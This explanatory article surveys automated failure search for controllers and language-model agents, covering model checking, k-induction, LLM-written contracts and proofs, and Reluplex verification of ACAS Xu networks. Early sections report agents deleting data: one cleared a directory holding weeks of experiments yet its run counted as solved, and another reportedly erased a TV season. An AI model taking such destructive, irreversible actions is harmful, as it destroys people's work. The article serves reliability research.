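# Automated search for rare failures in controllers and language model agents

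## Trajectories, properties and why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Automated failure search uses algorithms to find sequences of events that make a system break one of its rules. Engineers use it on aircraft collision avoidance systems and self-driving cars, where a fault may appear only after a long, unlikely series of events. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models that run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. Such systems can pass thousands of tests and still fail on some other sequence. Testing every sequence is rarely possible, because five possible events at each of 20 steps produce about 95 trillion sequences.

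### Controllers, agents and their environments

A *controller* is a program or neural network that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses the next action, like the software that tells a pilot to climb when another aircraft comes too close. A *language model agent* runs in a similar loop, in which a language model calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The *policy* of a controller or agent is the written or learned rule that maps its observations to actions. The *environment* is everything the controller or agent acts on and observes. For an agent on a company network, this includes the files, the servers and the colleagues who change things while it works. Testing in the real environment is often slow or dangerous, so most methods use an *environment model*, a formal or simulated stand-in.

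A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run from start to end. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for near-collisions between simulated aircraft and describe a trajectory with two functions. The controller's function takes every observation so far and returns the next action. The environment's function takes every action so far, plus random disturbances such as wind or other traffic, and returns the next observation. A collision depends on both functions, so the analysis has to cover the *closed loop*, meaning the controller and environment interacting over many steps.

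For language model agents, each step usually consists of a thought, an action and the observation that comes back, as in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The 2,518 runs in that study averaged 28 steps on software repair tasks and 33 in an interactive terminal, and the longest reached 200.

### The backup example

For example, an agent that tidies a company's shared drive might have one firm rule: never delete a file without a current backup, meaning a copy newer than the file's last edit. In a typical job, the agent copies a file to the archive and records in its notes that a backup exists. After working through some other files, it checks the notes and deletes the original.

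The flaw is that the agent's notes still list the backup after somebody has edited the file, and the agent never compares the copy with the original. This is nearly always harmless because nobody edits the file between the backup and the deletion. But in 1 job out of 10,000, a colleague saves a change in that interval, and the agent then deletes the only copy of that change.

The example is invented, but real runs come close to it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that was building a project when it got the message "No space left on device". It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and destroyed weeks of computation. The run counted as solved. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a case at the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks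 before release*. An agent with access to the production server reportedly deleted the finished season. The backup system had failed, so the crew had to recut everything from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. On either account, the loss required both a deletion and a missing backup.

### Safety, liveness and violating trajectories

A *property* is a precise statement of what must never happen, or must eventually happen, in a trajectory. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally define a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

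A *safety property* rules out some bad event. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, any sequence that breaks a safety property has a finite opening part whose every continuation also breaks it. The backup rule is a safety property because once the agent has deleted a file with an unsaved edit, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable, and we can identify the step where it went wrong.

A *liveness property* requires that some good event eventually happens, such as the agent archiving every file on a list. Every finite opening of a trajectory has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. An agent that has archived nothing after 500 steps might still start at step 501, so a finite log can never show that it violated the property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement can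 always be split into these two parts.

The split matters for search. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that one concrete run is enough to refute a safety property, while refuting a liveness property takes a formal argument. With a deadline, one run is enough to refute a requirement that something eventually happens. For example, their list of safety properties includes one that requires a vehicle to come near its goal within 100 seconds, and a finite recording can show that the vehicle missed this deadline.

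A trajectory that breaks the property is a *violating trajectory*, or a counterexample in the model-checking literature. Recognising one can take more information than the agent has. In the backup example, the agent's notes look correct, so a checker must find out from the environment when the file last changed.

### White-box and black-box access

The tester's access to the system determines which searches are possible. With *white-box* access, the tester has a description of the system that a program can analyse, such as source code or the weights of a small neural network. With *black-box* access, the tester supplies inputs and observes the outputs. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box if its internals are available but too complex to analyse. By that standard, a network with millions or billions of parameters is a black box even when the tester has its weights.

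In much work on language models, researchers cannot reason logically about every output, but they have far more access to the model than a customer using a commercial interface. For example, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, can read the probability a model assigns to each token and adjust its weights.

White-box access makes proofs possible, but a proof has to account for every possible execution, which quickly becomes hard as systems grow. Lee and colleagues note that people who verify real systems therefore often simplify the model or check only part of it. Black-box methods can run the full software, but they generally cannot show that no failure exists.

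### What 3,000 clean test jobs show

Suppose the company tests its agent on 3,000 random jobs before release. Each job has a 0.9999 chance of going well, so the chance that all of them do is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. That leaves the testers about a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure. Violations occur on average once per 10,000 jobs, but the company would need to run about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

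The testers do not know the true rate, of course. What they have is a clean record, and the question is how high a failure rate p is still compatible with it. The chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 3,000 jobs without a failure, the bound is 0.001, ten times the agent's true rate. The bound is correct but loose, and only more runs will tighten it.

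| Test jobs | Chance of seeing the failure | Upper bound on the rate if all jobs are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

Calling the test jobs "independent" here assumes that they come from the same *reference distribution* as the real ones. This is the stated distribution of inputs or events used to define the failure probability. Testers easily break this assumption. If the company tests on a copy of the drive that no colleague ever edits, the agent will pass a million jobs.

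The runs must also be independent draws from that distribution. Repeating a task is a weaker test than trying a new one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed at the task. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. In the extreme case where the task alone determines the outcome, 3,000 runs consisting of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the bound is 1 in 10.

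Repeated tests are still necessary because a language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) stress in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same test can pass once and fail the next time with no change to the agent. They also find no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is large or varied enough, so practitioners use their own judgement for each project.

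Hand-written tests help only where somebody has imagined the failure. A tester who thought of an edit between backup and deletion could write that test quickly. This example is also easy to search, because three slots and three kinds of event (a backup, an edit or a request to delete) give only 27 sequences. Exactly one of them breaks the rule, given that the agent refuses to delete a file it has never backed up. The failure is rare because colleagues seldom edit files at the wrong moment, but a search that chooses the events itself does not have to wait for that to happen.

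### How small risks add up

A deployed agent takes many more steps than a tested one. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1%. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to steps that are each right 99% of the time, and the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps.

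Multiplying in this way assumes that steps fail independently, and they don't. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of dependent calls to software services, GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time. That rate predicts about 35% success on chains of 20 segments, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which skips some of the earlier checks in a chain. The rest probably arises because a model that handles the early segments of a task tends to handle the later ones too, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

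The chance of a violation somewhere in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, however the steps depend on each other. A run of 1,000 steps, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation, therefore has at most a 1% chance of containing one. If violations cluster in the same runs, the chance is lower.

The per-step figure itself is less reliable. A rate that testers measured on short, clean runs may be too low for step 800 of a messy one. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous one was. Some of that may be task difficulty, since hard tasks produce errors in clusters anyway. Zhao controlled for difficulty by giving two open models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared.

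Wang and colleagues therefore write the chance of getting through N steps without a violation as

(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

where λₜ is the chance that the first violation comes at step t, given that none came before. This is exact under any dependence. The trouble is that it replaces one unknown number with N of them.

Risk also accumulates over deployments. At 1,000 jobs a day, the backup agent destroys somebody's work every ten days on average, or about 100 times over a million jobs. Yang and colleagues point out that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

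### What a search can return

Searches that try to improve on waiting for failures to occur return one of three results. A *proof* shows that no trajectory of the system, as modelled, breaks the property, sometimes only up to a stated number of steps. A *violating trajectory* is a run that breaks the property. A *probability estimate* gives the rate of violations under a reference distribution.

None of them substitutes for the others. A search for violating trajectories, known as *falsification*, tends to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. The failure it finds may also be of little interest. Lee and colleagues observe that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, so a collision is nearly always reachable,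 and the likelihood of the path to it is what matters. For the backup agent, a logic solver could find the sequence backup, edit, delete without running any jobs. The figure of 1 in 10,000, however, has to come from data on how often colleagues edit files, or from sampling that makes such edits common and then corrects for the change.

*Algorithms for Validation*, the textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also separates falsification, probability estimation and formal methods. The following sections are arranged by kind of evidence, from proofs to violating trajectories to probability estimates, first for controllers and then for language model agents.

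## Bounded model checking: exhaustive search up to a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking encodes all runs of at most k steps as one logical formula. A program called a solver then determines whether any of those runs breaks the property. If one does, the solver returns it as a violating trajectory. Otherwise, the solver has proved that the property holds for every run of up to k steps, however unlikely, but a longer run could still break it.

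### Transition systems and the formula for depth k

The tester first describes the system as a *transition system*. A state s gives a value to every variable, and three formulas describe what can happen:

- I(s) is true if a run can start in s.
- T(s, s′), the transition relation, is true if the system can move from s to s′ in one step.
- B(s) is true if s is a bad state, meaning one that breaks the property.

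T covers the closed loop, so it includes the controller's actions and anything the environment may do. It contains no probabilities, so a colleague's edit at the wrong moment is treated as either possible or impossible.

Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced the method. For a property of this kind, their formula for depth k uses k + 1 copies of the variables, one for each state of the run:

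I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Any assignment of values that makes the formula true describes a run that starts in a permitted state, takes only permitted steps and passes through at least one bad state. Testers usually start with a small k and raise it by one each time, so the first violation they find is one of the shortest. A short violation is easier to understand than a failure in a long log.

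### The backup example in three bits

Three bits per file are enough to model the agent that deletes files based on outdated notes. Bit b is true while the archive holds a current backup, f is true once the agent has made any backup, and d is true once it has deleted the file. All three start false.

While the file exists, a backup makes b and f true. An edit makes b false but leaves f alone. A deletion makes d true and is possible only if f is true. Nothing changes after a deletion. A step may also leave all three bits as they are, for example when the agent refuses a request to delete. T joins these cases with "or", and the case for deletion looks like this:

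f ∧ ¬d ∧ d′ ∧ (b′ = b) ∧ (f′ = f)

The sign ¬ means "not", and the primed letters are the values after the step. A state is bad if d ∧ ¬b holds, meaning that the file is gone and the archive has no current copy.

At k = 1 the formula has no solution. A bad state after one step would require a deletion in that step, and a deletion requires f, which starts out false.

At k = 2, the deletion would have to be the second step, so f would have to be true after the first. Only a backup makes f true. But a backup also makes b true, and the deletion does not change b, so again there is no solution.

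At k = 3 there is room for an edit in between, and the solver returns this run:

| Step | Event | b | f | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | false | false | false |
| 1 | backup | true | true | false |
| 2 | edit | false | true | false |
| 3 | delete | false | true | true |

Four states of three bits each give 12 variables and 4,096 possible assignments, and only this one satisfies the formula. The sequence is rare in the company's daily work, but its rarity doesn't affect the solver's search.

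### How the solvers work

A *SAT solver* (short for satisfiability) takes a formula of true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. Many solvers build on a procedure that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published in 1960. The solver tries a value for one variable and derives what follows, much like the argument for k = 2 above. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries another value. Modern solvers also record which choices caused the contradiction, and each record can rule out a huge number of other assignments. No known method is fast on every formula, but formulas from real designs are often much easier than the worst case.

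A more detailed model would store two times, c for the copy and e for the last edit, and use c > e in place of the bit b. An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) can handle such a formula. Typically, a SAT solver inside it treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable, and an arithmetic component checks whether the chosen comparisons can hold together. If the SAT solver sets c > e, e > t and t > c to true for some third time t, the arithmetic component rejects the combination because no three numbers satisfy it, and the search continues. SMT solvers also work with machine integers, arrays and real numbers, so testers can write a program's variables, or the arithmetic of a small neural network, directly into the formula.

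The method can also refute some liveness properties, which no finite log can do. In a system with finitely many states, a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever. Biere and colleagues illustrate this with a three-bit register that should take in a zero at each step until it is empty, meaning all its bits are zero. A design error feeds in ones instead. The formula for k = 2 describes three non-empty states and a step from the last back to one of the three. Setting every bit to one satisfies the formula, so the register can stay full forever and never become empty.

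### From k steps to runs of any length

The obvious repair is to let the backup agent delete a file only if b is true, which means comparing the copy with the original just before deleting. The formula then has no solution at k = 3 or k = 10, but these results alone do not rule out a violation at step 50.

In 2000, Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published a way to close this gap, now known as *k-induction*. A solver first checks the base case, that no run reaches a bad state within its first k states. It then checks the induction step, that a bad state can never follow k good states in a row, even if the first of them is not a starting state. If both checks pass, no run of any length reaches a bad state.

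For the repaired agent, k = 1 is enough. The base case holds because the file still exists at the start. For the induction step, suppose that a good state leads to a bad one, in which the file is gone and b is false. If the file was gone before the step, nothing has changed, so the earlier state was bad too. If the step deleted the file, the new rule required b to be true, and the deletion left it true. Both cases contradict the assumption.

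Some correct designs need a larger k. Suppose the company keeps the old rule that a deletion requires f, but makes the agent cross out its note whenever the file changes, so that an edit clears f as well as b. This design is also safe, but the induction step fails at k = 1 because it covers unreachable states too. The solver returns a state where f is true and b is false, followed by a deletion, although no real run reaches that state. At k = 2 the solver would also have to find a different good state that leads into it, and there is none, because a backup makes b true and an edit makes f false. If the earlier state didn't have to be different, the system could stay in the unreachable state for any number of steps, and the proof would fail at every k. Engineers can also stay at k = 1 and add a fact to the property, here that f is never true unless b is. Such a fact is called an *invariant*,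 and finding the right ones has traditionally taken much of the manual effort in verification.

Searching deep enough can also give a full proof. If there are no violations up to a depth called the *completeness threshold*, there are none at any depth. The repaired agent has four reachable states. It starts with no backup, gets to a current backup in one step, and from there reaches either an outdated backup or a safely deleted file. All four states lie within two steps, so a check at k = 2 proves the property for runs of any length. The original agent has a fifth reachable state, the bad one, at step 3.

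The threshold is hard to find for larger systems, but Biere and colleagues proved several bounds on it. One is the number of states, which is up to 2ⁿ for n bits and usually far too large to use. A tighter one is the *diameter*, the smallest number of steps within which the system can get from any state to any other state it can reach. Checking the diameter requires a more complex kind of formula, which they knew of no efficient way to solve. An ordinary SAT solver can determine a third bound, the length of the longest run that never revisits a state. This bound can be very loose. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but a run can visit all the states before it repeats one.

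### Why SAT solvers replaced decision diagrams for finding bugs

Before 1999, the standard tools for large designs stored sets of states as *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs), graphs that give every logical formula a single standard form. A diagram of all reachable states is enough to determine whether a safety property holds at every depth. But the diagrams can outgrow the computer's memory, and their size depends heavily on the order of the variables, which engineers often had to arrange by hand. Biere and colleagues put the usual limit at hundreds of state variables, while SAT solvers could already handle formulas with thousands.

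Their experiments used designs that decision diagrams were known to handle badly, so the results show where the new method helps but don't measure how the methods compare on average. One design was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. The better of two decision-diagram tools needed more than a gigabyte of memory for the ninth output bit and got no further. A SAT-style prover verified all 16 bits in about 18 minutes, using at most 5 megabytes.

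The difference was larger when the design contained a bug. For a circuit that gives 15 users turns at a shared resource, Biere and colleagues removed some of the timing assumptions so that a request could wait forever. The decision-diagram tool took 24 minutes to find a violating run, and the SAT-based tools took about a second. On the correct version, the SAT-based tools could show only that no violating run of length 5 or 10 existed. Without a bound on how long a violating run might be, they could not prove the property.

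That trade-off suits engineers who want to find bugs, and chip designers quickly adopted the method. Biere's group soon checked safety properties of a PowerPC processor at Motorola. Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda extended the method to software with CBMC, a checker for C programs, and shared the 2018 Computer Aided Verification conference award with the original inventors, according to JKU's *Bounded Model Checking*. CBMC copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times, so its bound limits the number of loop iterations.

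### State explosion and abstraction

The number of possible states multiplies with each part added to a system, a problem known as *state explosion*. One file under the repaired agent has four reachable states, so 100 files have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. If only one event happens at a time, reaching the furthest state takes 200 steps, compared with two for a single file. The formula for 200 steps covers 201 states of 300 bits each, so it has 60,300 variables. A solver doesn't have to list the states, but it may still have to account for an enormous number of orders in which the events can happen.

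The files here do not affect each other, so a tool can check one and ignore the other 99. This does not work when the parts interact, for instance if the archive runs out of space and a new backup overwrites an old one.

Engineers then turn to *abstraction*, which replaces part of the system with something simpler that allows every run the original allows, and possibly more. If no run of the simpler system is bad, no run of the real one is either. However, abstraction can cause false alarms. Suppose someone simplifies the repaired agent by letting b take any value after each step. The solver will return a run in which the agent makes a backup and deletes the file, and b then turns false. This violating trajectory is *spurious*, because no real event turns b false at that point. A common remedy is to replay each reported run on the full system and, if it is impossible there, add back just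 enough detail to exclude it. Here the missing detail is that b stays the same after a deletion.

### Language models that write the contracts

Functions in a large program often rely on conditions that nobody has written down, which makes it hard to check them one at a time. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) present BMC-Agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to propose these conditions and CBMC or a similar bounded model checker to test them. For each function, the model reads the code and some of the places that call it, then writes a *contract* stating what must be true when the function is called and what the caller may rely on afterwards. The model also chooses which errors to look for, how many loop iterations to cover and which of the called functions to analyse in full. BMC-Agent replaces the other called functions with *stubs*, which can return any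 value that their contracts allow. This abstraction keeps each formula small.

In Sun and colleagues' example, a function reads four bytes from a given address without checking that four bytes are there. The model's first contract requires only that the address is not empty. The checker finds a failure when fewer than four bytes are readable, but no caller in the program can produce that case. The model therefore changes the contract to require four readable bytes, and the function passes. The checker then tests whether each caller meets the new condition.

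This repair step could easily hide real bugs, because a strict enough contract excludes any violation. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check whether a known caller could break the new condition, and rejects the change if one could. In an analysis of 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely with language models, it rejected 95 such changes over 611 rounds of refinement. The check covers only known callers, so an outside program could still pass the four-byte function a shorter buffer.

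Sun and colleagues compared BMC-Agent, which uses the CBMC engine, with CBMC alone on 29 Linux driver programs, each with a reachable error state. CBMC found a path to the error in 10 programs and gave no answer on the other 19. BMC-Agent found one in 18, including all of those 10. The two had identical results on 27 smaller tasks from an Amazon library, most of which CBMC could already handle. So the language model helps by splitting up problems that are too big for one formula. Because every driver program contained a reachable error, that part of the test could not reveal false alarms.

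BMC-Agent did raise false alarms on VibeOS, where manual review confirmed 21 of its 43 candidate bugs. FM-Agent, in which a language model also does the checking, reported 120 candidates, of which 20 were real. But FM-Agent found six cases where a function broke its documented behaviour, such as by reporting success after a partial failure, and BMC-Agent found none. The solver could check only the properties written into the formula, which were mostly about memory and arithmetic.

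Before reporting a bug, BMC-Agent also has one model write a program that reproduces the crash and another check whether the situation could arise on the real system. On a subset of 47 functions, removing this second check cut the confirmed bugs from 11 to 1, partly because the check also guides the repair of contracts. The comparison favours the full system, which had already found those 11 bugs, but the drop is still large. The whole analysis cost roughly 15 cents per function.

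The best evidence comes from Linux developers outside the project. By 23 November 2026, they had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues sent them. Most of these fixes concern clocks and power management when a device fails to start, suspend or resume properly, which ordinary use rarely triggers. The team confirmed another 68 defects in 11 other projects. Of these, 51 were in software already tested continuously by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for automated testing with random inputs. This result is a little less impressive because 32 of the 51 were in a single program that had joined the service only that year.

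BMC-Agent also found no violations in many functions, including some that decode data in the encryption library OpenSSL. This means that none exist within the loop bound, provided the contract is correct and the stubs cover everything the real functions can do.

### Proofs that hold up to an input size

A proof can limit the size of the input instead of the number of steps. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that its model Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. The project turned each test into a theorem that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the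 proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant with a small core program that checks every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

Bounded model checking unrolls a program's loops up to a fixed number of iterations. Sun and colleagues set CBMC to cover 64 iterations in the Amazon library tasks, whereas a program that reads a 64 MB file one byte at a time loops 64 million times. A proof that covers so many iterations has to use induction and invariants instead of unrolling, which makes it longer. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's proofs run to about 180 million lines in total. The same work found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

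The 64 MB limit on file size applies to all of these no-crash guarantees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists other limits. The guarantees cover 239 test programs, so they exclude any library function that no test calls. They also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a formal model of how Linux behaves.

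The project also proved a different kind of property, that a program computes the right result. OpenNET describes one such proof, with no stated size limit, for an interpreter that runs part of the Python language. The proof shows that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python, but the team still had to check whether that description matched Python's actual behavior. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases.

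Most computers that run such libraries use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In the same month, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published the first machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program from start to finish. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof about the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler.

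### When the property is wrong

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in proving the wrong specification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write programs and prove them correct. They found that the formal specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 entries, although the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw on their work at a verification company to argue that writing the specification and the model is now the bottleneck.

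Even the three-bit example has this problem. The formula for a bad state, d ∧ ¬b, matches the company's rule only because nothing in T can change b after a deletion. If we add an archive disk failure that can make b false at any time, the solver finds a new violation in the repaired agent at k = 3: backup, delete, disk failure. No condition on the deletion can prevent it. If the rule concerns only the moment of deletion, the agent did nothing wrong and the formula needs correcting, but if the company wants its files to survive, it needs a second archive. The original three-bit model doesn't include backup failures, although the Swedish television crew lost its season after one.

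## SMT solving for neural-network controllers

Engineers can turn a trained neural network into a logical formula, much as they do with an ordinary program, because its weights are fixed and computing an output takes only multiplication, addition and one simple nonlinear step per neuron. An SMT solver can then search a whole range of inputs, including those that tests never try, for one that produces a forbidden output. The search is hard because each neuron's nonlinear step can double the number of cases.

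### How a ReLU network becomes a formula

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum z. In the networks that solvers handle best, it then applies a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's output is a = max(0, z).

The sum is a linear equation, and solvers can deal with thousands of those quickly. The ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces:

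(z ≥ 0 ∧ a = z) ∨ (z ≤ 0 ∧ a = 0)

The neuron is *active* in the first case and *inactive* in the second. Once the solver has fixed a case for every neuron, the whole network is linear. The standard simplex algorithm can then determine whether any input satisfies all the equations and inequalities.

To check a property, the tester adds constraints that limit the inputs to the permitted range and negate what the property requires of the output. As in bounded model checking, a solution is a violation, and if there is none, the property holds for every input in the range.

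A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any solver to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The paper's solver, also named Reluplex, is built to avoid most of the combinations in practice.

### A network with two neurons

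Katz and colleagues explain their method on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

z₁ = x, a₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = −x, a₂ = max(0, z₂)

y = a₁ + a₂

The output is the size of x without its sign. (The original text describes it as equal to x, which is true only when x is not negative.) Suppose x measures how far a boat is off course, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and y is how hard the controller turns the rudder. The property is that y never exceeds 1. Listing all the cases gives this table:

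| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What follows | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x | 1 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

No case allows y to exceed 1, so the property holds.

A solver can save work by calculating bounds first. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so do z₁ and z₂. Both a₁ and a₂ must then lie between 0 and 1, and y between 0 and 2. With these bounds, the solver could prove that y never exceeds 2 without checking any cases. The bounds are too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, because they allow a₁ and a₂ to both be large, which is impossible.

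The solver therefore splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is active, x is at least 0, so z₂ is at most 0 and the second neuron contributes nothing. Then y = x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, the same reasoning gives y = −x, which is also at most 1. In both cases, splitting on the first neuron also determines whether the second is active. In the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the state of the rest.

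Reluplex also puts off splitting. Suppose the tester asks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. Reluplex treats z and a as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It starts with everything at 0 and raises y to 0.5, then raises a₁ to 0.5 to make the sum correct. This breaks the ReLU rule because z₁ is still 0, so Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5 as well, which forces x to be 0.5 and z₂ to be −0.5. The second neuron's output is still 0, which is correct because z₂ is negative, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also traced each contradiction back to the choices that caused it, as modern SAT solvers do.

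### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore trained 45 networks that approximate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

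Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, for a total of 300 ReLUs, and about 13,000 parameters. The five outputs are scores, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

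General-purpose solvers could solve few queries about networks of this size. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and the optimisation program Gurobi on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Two of the SMT solvers solved none, the other two solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one.

The team then checked ten properties that mattered for the aircraft. Six of them show the range of results:

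| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated in 35 | 23 hours |
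| Intruder fairly distant and not ahead: advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other four. The violation in the last row was a real fault, an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the third row were harmless, and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues regard this as acceptable.

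Run time depends heavily on the size of the input region the property covers. For one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changing the input's values by up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

In 2019, Katz and others released Marabou, a successor that handles more kinds of network and can divide the work among several processors. Researchers still build on the original method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

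### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions. Katz and colleagues therefore suggested combining their method with an analysis of the flight paths.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop. The analysis makes the controller's task easier by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Each run starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart. A run violates the property if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

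The search runs backwards from the collision:

1. It divides all possible collisions into small sets by position, speed, heading and previous advice. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn that led into the set.
3. It keeps only the earlier states in which a network would actually have advised that turn.
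4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it either reaches the starting distance, which means it has found a path to a collision, or has no earlier states left.

Step 3 would normally need a solver like Reluplex, because each set contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the network, so one run of the network gives the advice for a whole grid cell. This works for networks of any size if the state has few dimensions. But a proof then covers only the rounded controller, and each collision has to be replayed with the original controller to check whether it happens there too.

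Finding a collision that also occurred with the original networks usually took less than a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft is already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system turns it back into that path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

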